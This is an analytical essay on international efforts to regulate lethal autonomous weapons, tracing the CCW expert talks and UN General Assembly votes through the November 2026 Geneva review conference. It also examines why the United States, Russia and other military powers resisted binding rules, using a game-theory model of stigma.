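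The change of demand probably helped to win support. In 2020, 30 states backed a ban, and the Campaign now counts 130 in favour of a binding treaty. The two counts measure support for different things, and the difference partly explains the increase, since a government that wants to keep its air defences can endorse rules on autonomous weapons more easily than a ban on all of them. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to finish their discussions "with a view to future negotiations", according to the Harvard clinic. Drones also spread in Ukraine during those years and the ICRC made its own call for new law, so the whole increase in support cannot be attributed to the new wording.

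The campaign against killer robots has not won over the governments whose weapons matter most. The landmine campaign could make progress without the great powers because dozens of other countries owned mines and had to destroy them when they joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons that the leading developers refused to sign would cover far fewer weapons. Its influence on those developers would depend mainly on the example it set, or on their allies and suppliers distancing themselves.

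## The UN talks from 2013 to the November 2026 conference

In April 2013, the month the Campaign launched, Christof Heyns published a report on what he called "lethal autonomous robotics". Heyns, a South African law professor, investigated unlawful killings for the UN Human Rights Council. He asked every government to declare a national moratorium on testing, making, buying and using such weapons until there was an international framework for them. A government could have declared one within weeks without anyone else's consent, but no major military power did.

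Governments chose to hold talks instead, and in November 2013 they agreed to hold them in the CCW. The Human Rights Council decides by majority vote and deals with police forces as well as armies. The CCW deals with weapons of war, and its meetings gave treaty supporters access to military lawyers and arms-control diplomats who know the subject. But any party to the CCW can block a decision, so Russia and the United States each have a veto.

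### From informal meetings to a three-year mandate

The talks began slowly. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a page that follows the process, lists informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016. The CCW's parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 at their fifth review conference, a meeting held every five years or so to take stock. Despite its name, the group is open to every party and works much like a small diplomatic conference. It first met in November 2017, after a session planned for that August was cancelled because too few governments had paid their dues.

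The group's main early product was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because responsibility can't be transferred to a machine. Governments should also check that new weapons are legal before fielding them. The list includes a principle against describing the technology as if it were human and another protecting civilian research. Every government could accept the list because it didn't require any of them to change anything, but it put human responsibility into an agreed text for the first time.

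By the sixth review conference, in December 2021, dozens of governments wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia, India and the United States were among those that refused, and the conference ended without a mandate. It decided instead that the Group of Governmental Experts would consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). Campaigners regarded this as a failure, and many began to look for another forum.

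The parties tried again in 2023 and gave the group until the end of 2026 to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts were to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, put forward a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round of comments. The experts spent 30 days on it in formal session over three years, with many informal consultations in between.

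Thirty days is little time for a subject this complicated, and delegates at other CCW meetings spent some of their time on procedure. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reports that some governments had prevented substantial debate at past meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, blocking observers, or insisting on meeting only informally. By late 2025 it seemed hard to find a diplomat willing to chair the next review conference.

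Support for a treaty still grew. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) treats the statement as a high point of that session. By August 2026 the number of states had passed 70, according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026), and 66 of them were parties to the CCW, just over half of the convention's 128.

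### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, took up the subject in 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a draft each autumn, and the full Assembly votes on it again, usually in December. All UN members belong to both bodies, so the two results differ mainly because some delegations miss one of the votes.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Plenary (for, against, abstaining) | States against in the First Committee |
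|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

For 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number in favour in its title.

Attendance explains most of the movement in these figures, which people often read as a rising or falling trend. In 2024, for example, support rose from 161 in committee to 166 in plenary. The five extra votes came from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Support as a share of the states that voted or abstained has stayed flat, at between 90 and 93 percent in all six votes from 2023 to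 2025.

The resolutions' content changed more than their vote totals. The first resolution mostly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. When the committee approved it, Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must never have full control over decisions to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). In 2024 the Assembly arranged consultations in New York, which brought all states into the talks for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). That mattered to the many countries, mostly poorer ones, that have never joined the CCW. The 2025 resolution was the first to look ahead to negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) also highlights its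 warnings about an arms race and about weapons reaching armed groups.

The United States voted for the first two resolutions but, under a new administration, joined Russia in voting against the third, just as the Assembly began to mention negotiations. Much of the earlier consensus therefore probably depended on how little the resolutions asked for. A vote for the 2025 text was also not a promise to sign a treaty. The Assembly cannot legislate on weapons, and a government could vote yes while expecting the CCW's consensus rule to block any measure it opposed.

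### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report on Friday 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister announced the next day that 128 states had reached consensus, but the text was not yet public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The report contains a working description of lethal autonomous weapons, something governments had failed to agree on for more than a decade. On the last day the chair explained how he understood it. According to the United Nations transcript, which was made by speech recognition, he said the description depends on what a system can do. The group had rejected delegations' proposals to define the weapons by their intended purpose or main function. A government therefore cannot exempt a drone that can choose its own targets by arguing that its designers meant it for something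 else.

The description excludes weapons fired at a "specific group of targets". The chair reads this as a group that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they have only named a category and left the system to find members of it, the description still applies. On this reading, it would cover the Harpy, which looks for any enemy radar in an area, but probably not a missile sent against one identified column of tanks and left to choose among them.

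A week later, at a preparatory meeting for the review conference, the chair summarised the remaining elements. They first affirm that international humanitarian law applies, then set out prohibitions that follow from it and require control and human judgment, with measures for exercising them. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise the control directly or indirectly. Further measures reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, from design to use, on the principle that people must be able to understand how it will behave and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The last part covers responsibility and accountability.

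The document is more substantial than the eleven principles of 2019, but less so than the draft the experts had when the final week began. In its August paper, the ICRC listed the provisions it most wanted to keep, including a requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and detailed practical guidance on human control. The ICRC had already lost its argument for restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That limit appeared in versions of the rolling text as late as December 2025 but was gone by July.

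On the last day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises the Washington Post's reconstruction of the session, which drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The two delegations removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a reference to ethical considerations, and a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Each had brought about ten legal experts, nearly double the number from many other countries. UN staff had switched off the cameras, and observers from civil society had to leave the room.

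Delegates confirmed parts of this account in public. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few governments had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the loss of the ethical considerations and some of the guidance on applying human judgment in practice. France listed issues that still needed work, including legal reviews of weapons that armies modify after approving them and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. Neither Austria nor Panama named the governments responsible, which is normal diplomatic practice.

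The removal of "predictable" and "reliable" matters because a commander can only keep an attack within the law if the weapon does roughly what the commander expects. The group kept the more general idea that people should understand a weapon's anticipated effects, but understanding is much harder to check than reliability, which a testing officer can measure. The lost requirement to review targets was central to the Campaign's case because it would have made a person look at the machine's choice before the strike.

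Several governments also wanted to be sure that even the weakened text would not bind them. Türkiye stated for the record that the elements created no new obligations and that the word "must" in them referred only to duties states already had. It did not read the references to human judgment as requiring constant, direct control, and it did not want the group's work to serve as a step towards a treaty. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient basis for negotiations. The Campaign's member organisations had a tactical reason to judge it generously, because a text accepted by all 128 parties was their best argument for taking the next step in November.

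### The November 2026 conference

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. The day before, Løvold (2026) had reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations, including the European Union, speak. Russia did object, and it blocked the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how the dispute disrupted the opening. A procedural dispute carries little risk for the side that wants nothing to happen, since a conference with five working days can easily run out of time.

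Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations at once and finishing within a year, and about a dozen states backed that timetable. A clear majority supported a less demanding plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.

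Most of what followed took place behind closed doors. Løvold, a writer at Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, gives the fullest account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). His sympathies are obvious, and he relies on delegates for some details, but news agencies describe the same outcome. By Thursday evening, he writes, every operative part of the 2028 proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording that someone has not accepted. The text now included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Delegates had also begun to argue over whether a protocol would make new rules or mainly clarify existing ones.

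The text then lost strength step by step.

| When | What governments would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" that would mostly codify existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
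| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework to which governments attach protocols. The 2:00 version referred to an "instrument", which might or might not be binding, so the majority had already given up its main demand. Russia still refused. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed him to accept negotiations of any kind. He also objected to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", although the full title of the CCW begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions".

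The majority gave way on both points, and the conference ended on Saturday 21 November. Løvold holds both the United States and Russia responsible for weakening the text during the week. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the watered-down agreement to opposition from both countries. But the refusals Løvold describes on the last night came from Russia. The United States did not need to use its veto if Russia was going to use one, so it is hard to know whether the United States would have accepted the 2:00 text.

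### Half full or half empty

Under the new mandate, governments will continue talks in the CCW in 2027 and are to "elaborate" an accord by 2028. They have not agreed whether it will be binding. They could still adopt it as a protocol at a later meeting, but a single objection would block it.

The UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this agreement a "significant achievement" but also said people might see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. In the same report, Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, said governments had postponed the problem for two years. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose government had wanted to finish in one year, said diplomats are very slow.

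The successive mandates give Nakamitsu's reading some support, because the product they describe has become more definite each time. In 2021 the parties agreed to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 to formulate "elements of an instrument", and in 2026 to elaborate "an instrument". The verb "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, on a proposal sponsored by Russia itself, and the committee produced a treaty five years later. But that committee's mandate named a convention, and the committee could vote. Losing the word "protocol" in November therefore mattered more than losing "negotiate", and the consensus requirement matters more than either.

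The Campaign's reading fits the governments' behaviour better. Russia told the September meeting that it hoped the expert group would remain a forum for discussions, and two months later it had roughly that. At the same meeting the United States asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice, which amounts to a plan for long discussions. The majority also showed its opponents that waiting works when it retreated from a protocol to an undefined instrument in one night. Governments that want a binding text in 2028 will face the same veto, and more armies will have bought the weapons by then.

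The outcome also missed the target that Guterres and the president of the ICRC set in 2023, when they asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. They renewed their appeal in August 2026, but by then the most anyone hoped for was a decision to start negotiations. Negotiations will not have started when Guterres leaves office at the end of the year.

### The signs of stigma in this record

The first of the five signs of stigma is clear. Governments on every side, including Russia, now speak of human control, and all the CCW's parties have accepted it in an agreed text. In September the American delegate praised the expert group for taking the time to explain why control and human judgment are necessary for obeying the law. India referred directly to the stigma that campaigners are trying to produce, telling the same meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, that "Stigmatization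 of emerging technologies should be avoided." A government probably wouldn't warn against stigma unless it thought that stigma could one day constrain it.

The evidence for the second sign, concealment or excuses, is weaker. The deletions of 4 September happened with the cameras off. A week later, in open session, the American delegate praised the report as a collective success and attributed the remaining gaps to a lack of time. That suggests some reluctance to be seen removing safeguards. But governments also bargain in private over fisheries and tariffs, and here the two delegations kept their bargaining private, not the weapons. Russia said openly that it saw big advantages in autonomous weapons.

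The third sign is missing. Russia held up a conference, opposed a large majority and left with most of what it wanted. Critics complained, but no government is reported to have penalized Russia in any way, and the concessions all favored it. But Russia was already under heavy sanctions over Ukraine and had little goodwill left to lose in Geneva, so the United States would have been a better test of whether obstruction is penalized. The diplomatic record shows no government giving up a weapon it wanted, and there is no binding law.

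### Routes outside the consensus rule

The CCW itself contains a possible way around the veto. In September, Panama suggested that governments look into Article 8, which lets a majority of the convention's parties call a negotiating conference. That takes 65 parties, and 66 had said by August that they were ready to negotiate. This is only one more than needed, and stating general readiness is much easier than making a formal request that Russia and the United States oppose. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same way governments adopted the convention, which they did by consensus in 1980. Russia might therefore still be able to block a protocol, even if it couldn't stop negotiations from starting.

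The General Assembly could start and finish a treaty by vote. It did something close to this in 2013 for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the negotiating conference in March, and within days the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The Assembly would also include the countries outside the CCW, and a treaty made there could cover police and border forces, which the Campaign wants but the CCW does not provide for. But the Assembly could not make the leading military powers join. The 2017 nuclear ban treaty was negotiated under an Assembly mandate, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

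Willing governments could instead negotiate on their own, as Canada and its partners did over landmines. They could set their own voting rules and admit only states that shared the goal, which would protect the text from the kind of bargaining that took place in November. Some governments would have to host the talks, pay for them and take the diplomatic blame. The seven that proposed the one-year deadline are the obvious candidates, and Austria has already hosted an international conference on autonomous weapons, in Vienna in 2024. But the process would begin without most of the countries that build the weapons, and it would have no body like the CCW's expert group, which those countries' military lawyers regularly attend.

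The organisers would also have fewer governments behind them in any other forum, because more governments want a treaty than want to leave the CCW. South Africa wanted a clear negotiating mandate, but in September it cautioned against moving the talks because competing forums could deepen the divisions. Britain, India, Japan and South Korea all stressed the value of keeping the work in the CCW, where the major powers take part. The November outcome makes such governments harder to recruit in one respect, since they can reasonably say that everyone should wait to see what the CCW produces by 2028. Løvold, by contrast, thinks governments that are serious about legal rules must now pursue them elsewhere.

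The Arms Trade Treaty gives some idea of what they could expect if they did. China abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted it and joined seven years later. The United States voted for it and signed it, then announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. Russia abstained and has never signed.

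## Why the United States, Russia and other military powers refused binding rules

Russia made the last refusals in November, but other governments also opposed a binding treaty. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, quotes Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, who puts the opponents at about a dozen governments, including the United States and Israel. Most of them argue that the existing law of war is sufficient, though their positions differ more than this shared argument suggests. Some may believe it, and some may find it a convenient way to keep a useful weapon.

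### The American case

The United States has argued along the same lines since the CCW's expert group first met. Its paper for that meeting, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating every kind of weapon. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, sets out the arguments that American delegates have used since then. They argue that no treaty is needed to keep humans responsible, because commanders and operators already have legal duties to protect civilians whatever weapon they use. They also argue that a single standard of control would fit some weapons badly, because a crew shooting down incoming drones has much less time to think than the operator of a loitering munition over a city. Their third argument is that fixed standards would hold American forces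 back against enemies who ignore them.

The Red Cross replies that humanitarian law does not adequately address the specific risks of these weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Commanders must not attack civilians, but no existing rule specifies how much they must know beforehand about what a weapon that picks its own targets will hit. The United States would let each army decide, while treaty supporters want a common minimum standard.

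In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States also claimed that appropriate use of autonomy can "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities" (quoted in Edwards). This is plausible for some weapons. A missile that recognises its target and turns away from anything else may well kill fewer bystanders than an unguided shell. But the claim covers only appropriate use, which the proposed rules were meant to define. The argument works better against a total ban, which the Campaign no longer demands.

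The Pentagon has its own rules in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) explains that a working group first reviewed the military's past experience with autonomy. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as well as realistic testing and a legal review. Senior officials must also approve most lethal autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in an urgent case.

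The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every shot, though people sometimes think it does. Its term "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, by design, and a secretary of defense could rewrite the directive without asking Congress or any ally. In May 2026 the Lieber Institute still treated the 2023 version as current policy.

American delegates have defended this flexible standard word by word. In March 2026 they refused the phrase "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. By September they had made a real concession by accepting a text that includes both control and human judgment, but in the same week they helped remove the words "predictable" and "reliable". The American paper of 2018 had defended the directive by arguing that weapons which do what their commanders intend help them obey the law. Removing the two words is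 hard to reconcile with that argument, because an unreliable weapon does not do what its commander intends. The delegation may have thought the words too vague for a legal text, or it may not have wanted to give other governments a standard for judging American weapons.

The United States was open to an agreement without legal force. In 2024 it told the UN that the experts' mandate pointed towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument". In November 2026 it proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. It argued that governments could adopt such rules faster and update them as the technology changed, and that they would avoid having one law for the countries that ratified a treaty and another for the rest.

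The proposed timetable undercuts the argument about speed. The conference chair had suggested two years for a binding protocol, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. The other argument is correct but proves little, because any non-binding text treats everyone alike.

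### Russia

Russia's official position is close in substance to the American one. Its delegate repeated it at the preparatory meeting of September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. He said that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. He also said that the weapons could reduce the humanitarian harm of war, and that discussing them outside the CCW would be counterproductive. Russia has a veto in the CCW, so it naturally prefers to keep the discussions there.

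Diplomats told the Guardian that in November the Russians were filibustering, while the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept. Russia had not announced a position before the conference, and it then objected to the verb "negotiate", as Løvold reported.

Russia had a veto, so it could have let negotiations begin and refused the result. It may have fought over a verb instead because everyone would know if it blocked a finished treaty, while open-ended discussions can go on for years without forcing that choice. The majority could also easily take a nearly finished text to the General Assembly, as governments did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. The delegation reportedly gave a more mundane explanation, that it had no instructions to agree.

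### China

In April 2018 China told the expert group that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but that the ban should not cover developing them. Its position paper that month described such a weapon as one that acts without any human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped after launch, kills indiscriminately, and teaches itself to do things its makers did not expect. Hardly any commander would want a weapon like that, so China could support a ban and continue its own programmes.

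China's later statements favour rules without committing it to a date. At the CCW's 2021 review conference its envoy, Li Song, called for international rules on military AI and opposed using the technology "to seek absolute military superiority", a phrase that fits the United States best (South China Morning Post, *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*). In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", a condition that lets it delay indefinitely. In September 2026 China's delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to all, but did not say whether it should be a mandate for a treaty.

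According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Guardian in November listed China, Iran, Ukraine and other European states among those that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. That suggests China was closer to the majority than to Russia, which was certain to refuse, although expressing willingness did not commit China to anything. The better sign that China's position was moving came in September, when it joined the consensus on a description of autonomous weapons that covers ordinary loitering munitions like the Harpy and is far broader than its own 2018 description. Whether China would accept an equally broad prohibition is untested.

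### Britain, India, Israel, France and Germany

Britain has long argued that existing law is enough. In September its delegate mainly stressed preserving the consensus the experts had just reached and keeping legal, military and technical experts involved. India asked for enough time to continue deliberating and said that governments face "different security realities". It borders China and Pakistan, two nuclear powers with which it has fought wars. Israel, which makes the Harpy, opposed a binding agreement in November and had voted against the General Assembly's resolution the year before. Events in Focus (2026) names India and Israel among the countries that have repeatedly blocked negotiations, along with Australia, South Korea, Russia and the United States.

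France and Germany moved furthest toward binding rules. In 2017 they proposed a political declaration without legal force. On 22 October 2026 they joined 50 states in asking for a strict negotiating mandate, though Britain did not. Under this Irish-led plan, experts would have negotiated for 25 days in 2027 and delivered a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

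Three weeks later France and Germany had partly retreated. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that they and Britain now wanted to negotiate an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany an "international instrument". The Guardian went further and counted both among the countries that resisted a new law. These accounts are compatible. France and Germany had decided that it was time to negotiate but wouldn't insist on a binding result, perhaps because they hoped to keep Washington in the talks.

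France and Germany are among the few governments whose disapproval could hurt the United States. The pressure on it was limited because they were offering it a way to avoid binding rules.

### Do the usual explanations fit?

The difficulty of defining the weapons, which diplomats often blame, does not seem to explain American opposition to binding rules. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating because governments still had basic disagreements. In September 2026 governments agreed on a description, which the American delegate praised as something that had "long eluded us", but the United States still opposed a binding treaty eleven weeks later.

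The United States did not always consider a definition urgent. Its *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) said that the expert group did not need a working definition. The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) dismisses the demand for a definition as a "red herring". The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention supports this view, since it bans biological agents and toxins for hostile purposes without listing them. A treaty on autonomous weapons would still need a clear line between forbidden and regulated systems, and that line would be hard to draw. But governments draw such lines in negotiations, and Russia and the United States opposed negotiating any binding text.

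Verification is a more serious difficulty, because autonomy lies in a weapon's software. A government that refused mainly for this reason should want inspections, or at least records that investigators could examine after a strike. In September neither the American nor the Russian delegate asked for inspections, and the information exchanges the Americans proposed were voluntary. Brazil complained at the same meeting that the experts' text had lost its references to traceability, which would have helped investigators establish who or what had chosen a target.

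The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Biological Weapons Convention even though it has no inspections to verify compliance. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them. The lack of inspections then let the Soviet Union run a huge secret programme in violation of the treaty. Any American official who remembers this will want a way to check that Russia is complying with any new treaty.

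Military value fits the list of opponents better as an explanation. If it explains the refusals, the governments that make these weapons or expect to need them should resist most. The United States, Russia, Israel, Britain, South Korea and Türkiye all resisted binding rules in November, and they have substantial arms industries. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month earlier. Russia and the United States want "a freer hand" to develop AI weapons, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

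Ukraine and China are exceptions to this explanation, though. Ukraine depends on drones to survive, yet the Guardian listed it with the states willing to accept a new protocol. Ukraine needs the goodwill of European governments that wanted a treaty, and it may have expected to keep most of its drones under rules that regulate many systems and prohibit only some. China is also a leading developer, but it may have been content to let Russia take the blame.

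Fear of rivals is harder to separate from military value as a motive, since both lead governments to refuse. A government that values the weapon for its own sake would keep it even if every rival gave it up, whereas one that fears its rivals would accept a ban it trusted them to obey. We would therefore expect a fearful government to make conditional offers. The United States, for example, could offer to sign if Russia and China did and if it could verify their compliance. Its delegate made no such offer in September, although American officials do worry in general about a treaty that would constrain only the countries that comply. Singapore made a similar point more constructively at the same meeting, saying that it shared the wish for binding rules but doubted a treaty would be effective without the states that have the weapons.

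Campaigners answer that governments have made agreements in worse times. The Future of Life Institute points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both date from the Cold War. But the nuclear treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their bombs, and the biological weapons treaty covered weapons of doubtful use, so neither shows that rivals will give up something they badly want. The recent European departures from the landmine treaty, which ThePrint mentioned as background to the March 2026 expert talks, also weaken the campaigners' argument.

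### When a state builds whatever its rival does

At a summit on military AI in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An example with invented numbers shows how this works and how large a stigma would have to be to change the outcome.

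Suppose two rival powers must each decide whether to build autonomous weapons. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

| This state's choice | If the rival refrains | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 4 | −4 |
| Build, with no stigma | 6 | 1 |
| Build, with a stigma cost of 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Build, with a stigma cost of 6 | 0 | −5 |

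Without stigma, the state should build whether or not its rival does. If the rival refrains, the state gets 6 by building and 4 by refraining, because building gives it an advantage. If the rival builds, the state gets 1 by building and −4 by refraining, because refraining leaves it defenceless. The rival reasons in the same way, so both build and each gets 1, although each would have got 4 if both had refrained.

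A stigma penalty is what a government loses because others think building is shameful, such as votes, skilled engineers or the cooperation of allies. If the penalty is below 2, both governments still build and are each slightly worse off. At 3, a government prefers to refrain if its rival refrains (4 against 3) but still builds if its rival builds (−2 against −4). It refrains in both cases only if the penalty is above 5.

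In the middle range, the better choice depends on how likely the rival is to build. Let *p* be that probability. With a stigma cost of 3, refraining is worth 4(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, which is 4 − 8*p*, and building is worth 3(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, which is 3 − 5*p*. Refraining is better only if *p* is below one third, so the state must be more than two-thirds confident that its rival will not build. Inspections could provide that confidence and so allow a moderate stigma to work, even though they would not make the weapon any less useful.

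The stigma also has to reach both sides. Suppose journalists, voters and engineers can impose a penalty of 3 on the United States, but nobody can penalize Russia. Russia builds, and the United States builds too because it expects this. Stopping the United States alone would take a penalty above 5, and many Americans would object to bearing it. The complaint that enemies face no constraints may be self-serving, but it is valid under these assumptions.

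If a weapon has little military value, even a slight stigma may be enough to make governments give it up, as may have happened with blinding lasers. A treaty that regulates some weapons and prohibits others works partly for this reason. It lets an army keep its missile defences and anti-radar munitions, so the army has less to gain by breaking the rules. A complete ban might create more stigma, as Human Rights Watch once argued, but it would also need more stigma to work because governments would have to give up more.

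The example leaves out much of how real governments decide. They choose repeatedly, so the prospect of a rival's response next year can restrain them even if the weapons carry no stigma. They can also choose how much to build, and their estimates of the payoffs can change. If generals became convinced that fast autonomous weapons make accidental war more likely, the advantage of building them would shrink even if nobody thought them shameful.

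### Are the military powers indifferent to shame?

The United States works hard to justify its position, which a government indifferent to its reputation would not do. Its diplomats praised a report that they had helped to weaken, presented their weapons as good for civilians and proposed an alternative to the treaty they opposed. Russia comes closer to indifference, since it obstructed the conference in full view of the other delegations. Yet even Russia had promised in September to work constructively, and it endorses human control in principle.

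So the powers respond to the disapproval by putting effort into their language, but they change none of their plans because of it. In terms of the table, the stigma on each of them is probably still below 2. Their response gives campaigners somewhat more hope than indifference would, because campaigners could in principle increase a pressure that governments already feel.

Of the five explanations, military value and fear of rivals together account for most of the record of refusal. The difficulty of verifying compliance adds to that fear. The difficulty of defining autonomous weapons seems to have been more an argument that governments used than a reason they refused.

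### Softer commitments

The powers that refused a treaty did sign other texts. In February 2023 the United States announced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which drew heavily on Pentagon policy. Governments that endorse it agree to review new weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 had endorsed it by late 2024, though not Russia or China. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, appeared under a heading that includes arms control, but the declaration does not limit any kind of weapon. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version, of November 2023, dropped this.

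The United States announced the declaration in The Hague, at the first of three international summits on responsible military AI. About 60 governments endorsed a call to action there, including the United States and China. A similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a list of 20 principles. The 35 included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

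China stopped signing these texts after the first summit and the United States after the second. If the texts were steps towards a norm, one would expect the leading powers to keep signing as the demands grew. Leaving was also easy, since they had nothing to withdraw from and could simply decline to sign the next text. The countries that left the landmine treaty had to give formal notice and explain their reasons, and they drew a good deal of criticism. This difficulty of leaving is the strongest practical argument for binding rules, even among governments that might one day abandon them.

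The nonbinding texts may still do some good. An army that takes the American declaration seriously will test its weapons more carefully, which will make its soldiers and nearby civilians safer. Officials can also find it awkward to disown a phrase they have repeated for long enough. The United States accepted "control" in September after resisting it for years, which suggests that repetition has some effect.

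But these declarations on responsible use are poorly suited to stigmatizing autonomous weapons, and can make them more respectable, because they imply that a decent army may use them as long as it follows good procedures. The declarations supply only one of the five signs, the repeated language, because the signatories gave up no weapon and nobody penalized the governments that stayed out.

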